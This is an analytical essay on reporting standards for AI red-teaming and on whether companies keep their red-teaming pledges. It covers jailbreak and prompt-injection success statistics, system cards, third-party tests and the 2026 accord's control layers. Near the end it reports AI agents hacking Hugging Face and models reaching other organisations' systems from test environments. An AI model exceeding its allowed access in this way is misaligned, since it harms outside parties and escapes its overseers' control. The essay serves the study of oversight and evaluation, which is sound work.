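Guides written for red teams call for more detail than the OECD's questionnaire, but they differ on what to record. The fullest list is in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which details the kind of questions that Heidari, a co-author, presented at Carnegie Mellon's workshop that February. It covers some matters that other guides neglect, such as how much an exercise cost, who is responsible for the fixes, and why the organisers withheld or delayed any details.

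### Ten fields in four guides

| Field | NIST's misuse draft | Japan's guide | Forum's public tier | Feffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Yes | Yes | In outline | Yes |
| Goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team make-up and independence | Make-up and expertise | Staffing list | Testers' backgrounds | Yes, including insiders and outsiders |
| Level of access | Yes | Starting conditions and routes of attack | Models tested, if safe | Yes |
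| Time and resources | Yes | Dates and staffing | Optional | Yes |
| Instructions | Only the goal | Attack scenarios | General methods | Yes |
| Number of attempts | No | Only in the logs | No | No |
| Results | Summary and team's interpretation | Each successful attack | Main findings, if safe | Yes |
| Fixes | No | Yes | Risk before and after safeguards | Yes, and who makes them |
| What is withheld and why | No | No, because the report is internal | Sets out what to withhold | Yes |

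The columns aren't fully comparable because NIST and the Japan AI Safety Institute describe records that mostly stay inside the company or go to selected partners, while the Frontier Model Forum's column lists what it would make public about a biological test. NIST also asks for testers' instructions, but does so in its generative AI profile.

The number of attempts is the only report field that none of the four clearly calls for. OWASP's 2026 manual comes closer because it includes an attack success rate, which a team can't calculate without counting its attempts.

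### Why effort belongs in the report

Suppose each attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds with probability *p*. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%.

A team can use the same formula to set an upper limit on the success rate when every attempt fails. If 300 attempts all fail, the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence is just under 1%, the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^300 equals 5%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 straight failures would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this limit.

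| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% | Highest plausible rate if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

If a report says "the red team found no jailbreaks" without giving the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the safeguard fails a quarter of the time or less than once in 300 attempts.

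The limit applies only to attacks like those the team tried. Testing 300 prompts copied from public lists provides almost no evidence about a technique invented next month. Attempts may also not be independent. If a model's safeguards always fail on one task in 100 and never on the rest, its average failure rate is 1%. But 100 attempts at a single randomly chosen task would still have only a 1% chance of any success, because repetition doesn't help. An attacker who can switch tasks will find the weak one fairly quickly. A good report therefore gives results for each task as well as the average.

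A red-team report needs to include the hours spent as well as the number of attempts, since a program can send thousands of prompts overnight, while a virologist might spend a day on one conversation. The report also needs to define what counts as an attempt, because counting only the attempts that participants submitted for judging would have quadrupled the success rate in Gray Swan's 2025 competition.

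According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, especially when testers had limited access or resources. The make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can also change what an exercise finds.

### What past exercises disclosed

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting red-team results. Only three of the six exercises they examined came with public examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic released a full dataset of 38,961 attacks from one, but the organisers of the other two published only a selection. Organisers withheld some details they considered too sensitive. The sample was small, and the exercises date from the early days of chatbots.

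A much larger review looks at what organisers tell testers to do. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 38 exercises carried out by people and 190 works on automated attacks. Some authors published their full instructions in an appendix or code repository. Others kept them private to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red teaming without describing any instructions. The review doesn't count how many did each.

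Its appendix groups nine of the 38 manual exercises by duration and 19 by number of testers. Published reports on the exercises missing from those groups may still give the figures, so the counts are only a rough sign that basic facts are hard to find.

The public instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. One exercise told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single area of risk and divided it into categories. Human testers worked for between 30 minutes and two weeks.

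Feffer and colleagues then tested whether such differences matter. They took instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. They used a language model to rewrite each set to target harm to people's autonomy, bodies or minds, at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. The vaguest version might name only "physical harm", while the most detailed told testers to try to find out how to make the poison ricin.

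The same model turned each set into 100 attacks and refined them against five target models with public weights. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, which another model judged.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples of what to try | With examples, 21.7%; without, 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With definitions, 15.1%; without, 18.7% |
| Length | Short, 18.0%; medium, 14.9%; long, 19.2% |
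| Detail about the target harm | Low, 18.3%; medium, 16.1%; high, 17.3% |

The gap for examples is the largest, but the evidence for it is weak because only the Anthropic and UK AISI instructions included examples, and they differed from the other three in many ways. The evidence on detail is stronger because the researchers varied it deliberately. The average effect of detail was only about two percentage points, but it could be much larger for a particular model. Against GLM-5.2, broad instructions about physical harm worked 13.9% of the time, while those naming ricin worked 5.3% of the time, probably because the danger was easier for the model to detect.

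The choice of harm changed the odds of success by a typical factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of target model. If two developers publish success rates without the instructions their testers followed, readers can't tell how much of the difference between the rates comes from the models. The attackers in this experiment were programs following instructions written for people, so human testers might respond differently. The main patterns still held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as a target.

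The researchers recommend disclosing the instructions as part of the method. If the exact wording could help someone cause harm, a developer can instead describe features of the instructions, such as their length, the harm they name and whether they give examples.

### Proposed reporting standards

Reporting standards are more developed for benchmarks than for red teaming. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. The standard leaves out red teaming, but much of it would transfer easily. It covers the exact model version, which safeguards were active, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the results and whether anyone checked an automated judge's ratings against human ones.

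Three further criteria would improve the ten-field table:

- what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong
- how long the developer had to interpret the results before release
- whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant

The second of these is easy to overlook. A serious finding that arrives the night before a launch is unlikely to get proper attention.

Developers' reports from 2025 fell well short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each developer's best-documented test, the reports at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind. None of the three reports gave an example question or fully explained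 how testers drew out the model's abilities. These companies were among the most open at the time, and some competitors had published no report for their leading models.

A missing detail can make a test result misleading. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format that asks for one correct answer. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A red-team result can mislead in the same way if the goal is too easy or too hard to show a difference between two models.

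A broader scoring exercise, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), gave some developers better marks. It used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Safety evaluations made up only a quarter of the score, so a high mark doesn't show that readers could interpret a company's red teaming. xAI scored well despite never having filed an OECD report.

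The researchers also found 947 different section names in the documentation of five frontier models and in 100 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Information about usage alone had 97 labels, so readers may struggle to find a fact even when developers publish it.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a common format for system cards that software can read, listing the security flaws, safety hazards and fixes for each version. A customer could then follow a jailbreak from its discovery to its repair. This fits ordinary cybersecurity practice, where, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), the red team has to demonstrate a weakness and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the host organisation has to work with the team on a fix. AI red teaming hasn't yet shown the same commitment to coordination.

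*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors give their full report to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the conclusions and how much confidence to place in them. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions. If the company and the auditor disagreed about what to redact, an arbitrator would decide.

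*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes limiting developers to narrowly defined redactions and leaving editorial control with the evaluator, who would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Developers would also say which recommendations they planned to adopt and explain why they rejected any important ones.

This kind of independence already has a precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval.

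### Checking OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards

System cards have changed a lot since 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, has a chapter on robustness that comes close to a red-team report. The chapter covers a fixed set of jailbreaks, attackers that adapt over several turns, automated prompt injections, and a set of prompt injections from Gray Swan.

| Field | What the robustness chapter provides |
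|---|---|
| Risk addressed | Harmful help with biology, violence and hacking; agents that steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money |
| Goal | Get harmful help from the model, or redirect an agent through text it reads |
| Team make-up and independence | Mostly attacking programs, including OpenAI's own GPT-Red; an outside company, Gray Swan, for one test |
| Level of access | Jailbreak tests without production safeguards; Gray Swan's test with safeguards on |
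| Time and resources | The attacker's budget, measured in attempts |
| Instructions | The attackers' general task, but not the wording |
| Number of attempts | For Gray Swan's test, 1,810 attacks and up to 15 attempts per scenario |
| Results | Several measures, including an 8.5% attack success rate in Gray Swan's test |
| Fixes | Training the model against automated attacks |
| What is withheld and why | No statement |

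OpenAI discusses dangerous capabilities and production safeguards elsewhere, so a gap in this chapter isn't necessarily a gap in the card.

The best feature is how OpenAI scores models against adaptive attackers. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it resists all *n*. This is much closer to a real defender's position than an average over single prompts. On indirect prompt injections, for example, OpenAI reports that the model's average resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a big improvement, but about one attack in 480 still worked.

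Gray Swan's test measures the probability of at least one success in 15 attempts, which fell from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If every scenario were equally difficult, 8.5% would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 45% of the time. If attacks succeeded easily in a few scenarios and rarely in the rest, the extra attempts would add much less. OpenAI also charts the results for one and ten attempts, which helps readers judge between these possibilities.

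The attacks in that test came from competition rounds in early 2026, months before Astra's release, so the attackers did not design them to beat Astra's defences.

OpenAI also explains that its older models do badly on the fixed set of jailbreaks because it generated the prompts with programs told to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built that set the same way, the comparison exaggerates how much better Astra would do against new attacks.

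A similar problem arises when a model resists attacks mainly because it was trained on them. OpenAI took half of its fixed jailbreaks from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data. None of the ten fields covers this directly, but a report should include whether the developer trained the model on the test attacks or on others from the same source.

An outside tester's report can include information that is harder for a developer to describe credibly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers a later OpenAI model, gives an unusually clear timeline. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before release.

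SecureBio tested versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. An early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening (presumably the checks DNA suppliers make on orders). After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

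Much of this work used benchmarks, so it is only partly red teaming in the usual sense. But SecureBio covers the risk, its independence, its access, the dates, the main result and the fix in a few paragraphs, without giving information that would help somebody make a weapon. Its account also shows that OpenAI had four days to consider the final report.

**Anthropic.** The level of access is especially important in Anthropic's cards because Anthropic releases the same model in two forms, and a result for one can be a poor guide to the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic reported that the previous Fable model passed cyber requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and so performed about as well as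 that model did. The matching Mythos model scored far higher.

The June card also reports both internal and external red teaming of the cyber safeguards.

Anthropic may now rely more on red teaming in its decisions. A commentary on the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, argues that its assessments of the most serious biological and autonomy risks have become "largely vibe checks", because the models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. For biological and chemical risks, Anthropic also relies on red teaming and trials of how much the model helps people. That is reasonable when a test has become too easy, but expert judgement is harder to check than a score, so it matters more that readers know who the experts were, how long they worked and whether they disagreed.

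### What developers can fairly leave out

Preventing misuse is the strongest reason for secrecy. It justifies withholding working jailbreaks, dangerous answers, the finer details of a threat profile and sometimes the exact wording of testers' instructions. But a developer can usually still name the risk, describe the instructions and give the success rate, so the danger of misuse is not a reason to leave those parts of the report empty.

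When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share them with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The statement is more reassuring than the developer's word alone. The recommendation also fits the Forum's tiers, under which some biological details already go only to trusted experts.

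Security is a good reason to delay describing an unfixed weakness. But the delay should have a time limit, like the 12 months the Forum gives as an example, because some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, may never be fully fixable.

Commercial confidentiality can justify withholding training data, the design of a classifier or the price of a contract. It is a poor reason to withhold the number of testers or the hours they worked, because a competitor could do very little with either figure. Readers have reason to want these figures partly because a low one might embarrass the developer.

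When developers fear that publishing test questions would spoil later tests, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example, with dangerous content removed if necessary. A red team could likewise publish one attack that failed and one that no longer works.

None of these reasons normally justifies leaving out the team's make-up, independence, level of access, hours or number of attempts. There are two reasonable objections to publishing the number of attempts. If a jailbreak still works, attackers can use its success rate to judge how long to keep trying, so a developer might wait for a repair or publish a range. Companies could also inflate the total with thousands of weak automated prompts, but reporting human and automated attempts separately and explaining what they counted would address this.

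Some gaps may simply result from a lack of time. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers often produce their reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams under pressure. A standard form would help, because the red team could fill in most of the ten fields during the exercise instead of reconstructing them just before launch.

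## Whether companies keep their red-teaming pledges

System cards are one way to check whether companies do the red teaming they promised governments. Companies made the main promises in July 2023 and May 2024. In September 2026, six companies signed a new pact at the White House that relies on auditors instead.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first commitment as "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". This commitment covers weapons, hacking, control of autonomous systems, harm to society and wider national security. Under the sixth, companies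 agreed to publish reports on their models, including the adversarial testing they used to decide whether a model was fit for release.

The commitments left companies some room to argue about which models they covered. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then available. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under either version, a company could release a cheaper, slightly weaker model without red-teaming it and still keep its commitment.

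That autumn, before its AI summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in nine areas, one of which was evaluations and red teaming. A company could meet this request with a policy that promised very little.

Twenty companies have signed the commitments from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not develop or release a model. The commitments also list internal and external red teaming for severe and novel threats among the practices signatories should follow. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

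| Pledge | Red teaming | Testing by outsiders | What companies publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Internal and external, in named areas of risk | Yes, as external red teaming | Reports that include adversarial testing |
| UK request, autumn 2023 | A policy on it | Up to the company | The policy |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Yes, as external red teaming | A safety framework |
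| White House, September 2026 | Not mentioned | An independent auditor or evaluator | Nothing specified |

None of these pledges sets a minimum for hours, testers or attempts.

### The September 2026 accord

The new pact, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has one page of text and one page of signatures. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the earlier pact in 2023, did not sign this one.

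Companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent outsider who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

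None of the four mentions red teaming. The third comes closest, since it calls for an "external auditor or evaluator" to establish whether controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Attacking the model would be a good way to find out, but the evaluator could also read logs and interview staff. Another problem is that this standard judges controls against the company's own design, so a filter designed to catch 60% of dangerous requests would meet it by catching 60%.

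The accord is therefore weaker on red teaming than the 2023 commitments, but stronger on checking whether companies keep their promises, which nobody was responsible for doing in 2023.

At first the accord had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

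Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing". Shri Narayanan, also at USC, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

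The dates make part of the accord easy to check. It will be clear by New Year whether each company has hired an auditor, but people can argue for years about whether a company has done enough red teaming.

### Turning a promise into a score

To assess whether all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments had kept them, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. Three concern red teaming: whether the company did it internally, whether the company did it externally, and whether it covered every area of risk in the pledge. Another, under public reporting, covers whether the company reported on its adversarial testing.

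They then looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as system cards, blog posts and policies. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship. If they found no adequate evidence, the company scored zero, whether it had skipped the work or just hadn't written about it.

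Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Two people flipping coins to choose yes or no would agree on about 50%, so this rate is less impressive than it sounds. The team settled the rest by discussion. It blamed much of the disagreement on the pledges' vague wording, so a different team could reasonably have produced somewhat different scores.

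An alternative is to turn each promise into specific checks, or controls, before anyone assesses it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes this approach, which is common in finance, and warns that grading vague commitments directly leaves much open to interpretation. For a promise of external red teaming, the controls might be a contract dated before the release, a report that names the model version, and a manager's written response to each serious finding. A reviewer with access to the company's files could check all of these in a day, but an outsider relying on public documents usually couldn't.

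### What the scores show

The average score across the 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment, or part of one | Result |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% average |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% average |
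| Protecting model weights | 17% average |
| Red teaming in every area of risk named | 2 of 16 companies |
| Sharing information with governments | 2 of 16 companies |

The top result is inflated because companies that make no audio or visual models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every area of risk. More companies met the other two red-teaming indicators, internal and external red teaming. Wang and colleagues name every indicator that at least 14 companies met and every one that three or fewer met. These two are in neither group, so between four and 13 companies met each. Together, the three results put the average for the red-teaming commitment between 21% and 58%, which is much lower than for marking AI-generated content and at least slightly higher than for protecting model weights.

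These scores describe what companies had published by the end of 2024, and some system cards have become far more detailed since. They also leave out xAI, which didn't sign in 2023.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. Only four companies had one by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published theirs. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories named in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai).

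SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, assessed the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report low scores, which they say may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. Their more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them.

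SaferAI rates the quality of a company's promises, while Wang and colleagues based their White House scores on evidence that companies had acted on theirs. A company could get a low SaferAI rating for a vague framework and still run excellent red-team exercises.

### Companies that followed through

The best evidence that companies keep their pledges comes from outside testers, such as the government institutes' tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and SecureBio's published report on GPT-6.2 Astra. Both go beyond the 2023 pledges, which don't require a company to give outsiders special access or let them publish anything.

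*MIT Technology Review* had earlier found a similar pattern. A year after the first commitments, it asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues write that the results showed evidence of progress on red teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

Some companies have since set up standing programmes. In a July 2026 Microsoft post, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) describes the company's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts. Regional experts could help with the language gaps that Singapore's exercises exposed. The programme is good evidence that Microsoft wants outside testers, but a reader would still have to find out who attacked a particular model before its release to know whether Microsoft kept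 its 2023 promise for that model.

A company that changes its plans because of a bad result gives even better evidence that it takes testing seriously. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House signing. The delay was a much bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than writing a paragraph about red teaming in a system card.

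### Late reports and hurried tests

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and didn't publish its model card until about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the card would follow, and that it had already tested and red-teamed the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model.

Both answers depend on which releases count. OpenAI's is easier to defend, because the 2023 commitments were about models more powerful than earlier ones. Google's is weaker, because the public could already use the model, and calling it "experimental" would not make any dangerous ability less dangerous. If companies can avoid reporting by choosing a label, they will tend to publish late when they are in the greatest hurry.

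That April, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. This could be true of tests a program can run, but not of those that need several days of an expert's attention. OpenAI's answer would have been easier to judge if the company had published the hours its human testers spent on each model.

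A more serious allegation came in September 2026. According to Duball's summary of a *New York Times* report, OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, executives called in company emails for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. In a television interview the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company as increasingly focused on safety and said, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

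The Hugging Face hack, which began as a test, exposes a gap in the older pledges. In 2023 the companies promised to test models' hacking ability, but they didn't promise to keep the tests contained. Anthropic has reported four cases of its own in which models got into other organisations' systems from test environments. The 2026 accord improves on the older pledges by requiring controls to stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways.

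### What a company's silence means

A zero in the White House study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. They acknowledge that the company may still have acted on its pledge. The companies never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting.

A lack of published evidence is a stronger sign that a company broke its pledge when companies that do the red teaming usually publish. If 100 companies pledged external red teaming, 80 did it and 70% of those 80 published evidence, the 44 that published nothing would include 24 that had kept their pledge. If 95% published, only four of the 24 companies that published nothing would have kept it.

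For red teaming, the second case is probably closer to the truth, at least among large developers. A company gets good publicity from saying that outsiders attacked its model, and it can say so without revealing any jailbreaks. It has much better reason to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights, since details could help a thief. A zero for red teaming is therefore stronger evidence of a lapse than a zero for weight security.

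Google's missing model card shows how a scorer could still go wrong. In the first week after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release, anyone scoring the model on Google's own documents would have had to give it zero for red teaming, although Google maintained that it had done the work. If it had, a zero on the commitment to red-team would have been unfair. But Google had also promised to report on its adversarial testing. When a model is within the scope of the 2023 commitments, a company that tests it but publishes nothing has broken its promise to report, even though it has kept its promise to test.

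Some of the zeros may also come from pledges that didn't suit the companies. Wang and colleagues observe that the same commitments applied to businesses with very different roles, including some that mostly don't develop models. Calling a zero in such a case a broken promise would be harsh, though a company that signs a pledge it can't sensibly carry out is partly responsible for the confusion.

### Whether the red teaming was any good

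The scores are just as likely to overstate a company's red teaming as to understate it. Like the OECD's multiple-choice questions, a yes-or-no indicator can't separate a thorough exercise from a token one. Wang and colleagues deliberately set a minimum standard and gave credit for constructive steps, even when the same company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Full marks for external red teaming therefore mean only that a company described some external red teaming.

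Even the hardest of the three red-teaming indicators measures the breadth of testing, not its depth. OpenAI and Anthropic received the point because their exercises included every area of risk in the pledge. They would have received it even if experts had spent a month on one area and an hour on another.

A scorer who wanted to judge quality could replace the single mark for external red teaming with a few questions:

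- Did the testers finish early enough for the company to act on what they found?
- Did they attack the version that the public received?
- Could they publish their conclusions without the company's approval?
- Did the company change anything as a result?

A company could still pass with mediocre testers. To guard against that, the accord's auditors could repeat a sample of the attacks themselves or bring in a second red team for a few days. If the second team quickly found serious weaknesses that the first had missed, the company's board would learn more from that than from a certificate that all controls worked as intended.

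### Why some companies do better

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places in the White House study, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

Those two patterns are almost the same, because six of the seven early signatories belong to the Forum. The exception is Inflection, which signed in July with the others and scored 37%. One company's score isn't conclusive, but it suggests that signing early doesn't explain the difference in scores.

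Members' higher scores don't show that joining the Forum makes companies behave better. The Forum's entry requirements favour companies that were likely to score well anyway, and the commitments were written with such companies in mind. Membership also earned some of them a point directly, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence of sharing information about risks. But that was only one of 30 indicators, so it accounts for about three percentage points of a gap of more than 30.

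The leading developers probably scored higher because they already had red teams, published technical reports and expected journalists and regulators to read them. Money alone doesn't explain the results, since Apple and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world and scored 13% and 50%.

### Whether the pledges changed anything

Much of the red teaming that companies promised in 2023 was already happening. For example, OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-4 and Microsoft's exercises on Bing Chat came before either company signed a pledge. Rugaber and colleagues similarly point out that companies were already taking, or had previously promised, some of the steps in the 2026 accord.

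The White House study can't show how much the pledges changed what companies did, because it scored companies only once and has no earlier score for comparison. Its researchers suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it and, ideally, what they wouldn't have done without it.

There is better evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. The number of companies with a safety framework rose from four to 12 in the 14 months around the February 2025 deadline. Some might have published one anyway, especially as lawmakers in Europe and California were starting to require similar documents. But the signatories had promised a specific document by a specific date, so outsiders could check whether they published it, and most eventually did.

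A pledge that only describes current practice can also be useful later, if competition gives a company reasons to drop the practice. Biden's executive order has been revoked, but nobody withdrew the 2023 commitments, and an employee who is told to skip external testing can still point to them. It is hard to know how much that helps, since such arguments usually happen in private.

The accord's deadlines could allow a pledge's effect to be measured properly. Each of the six companies could state whether, on 28 September 2026, it already had an independent external auditor of its safety controls, what that auditor examined, and what changed after the signing.
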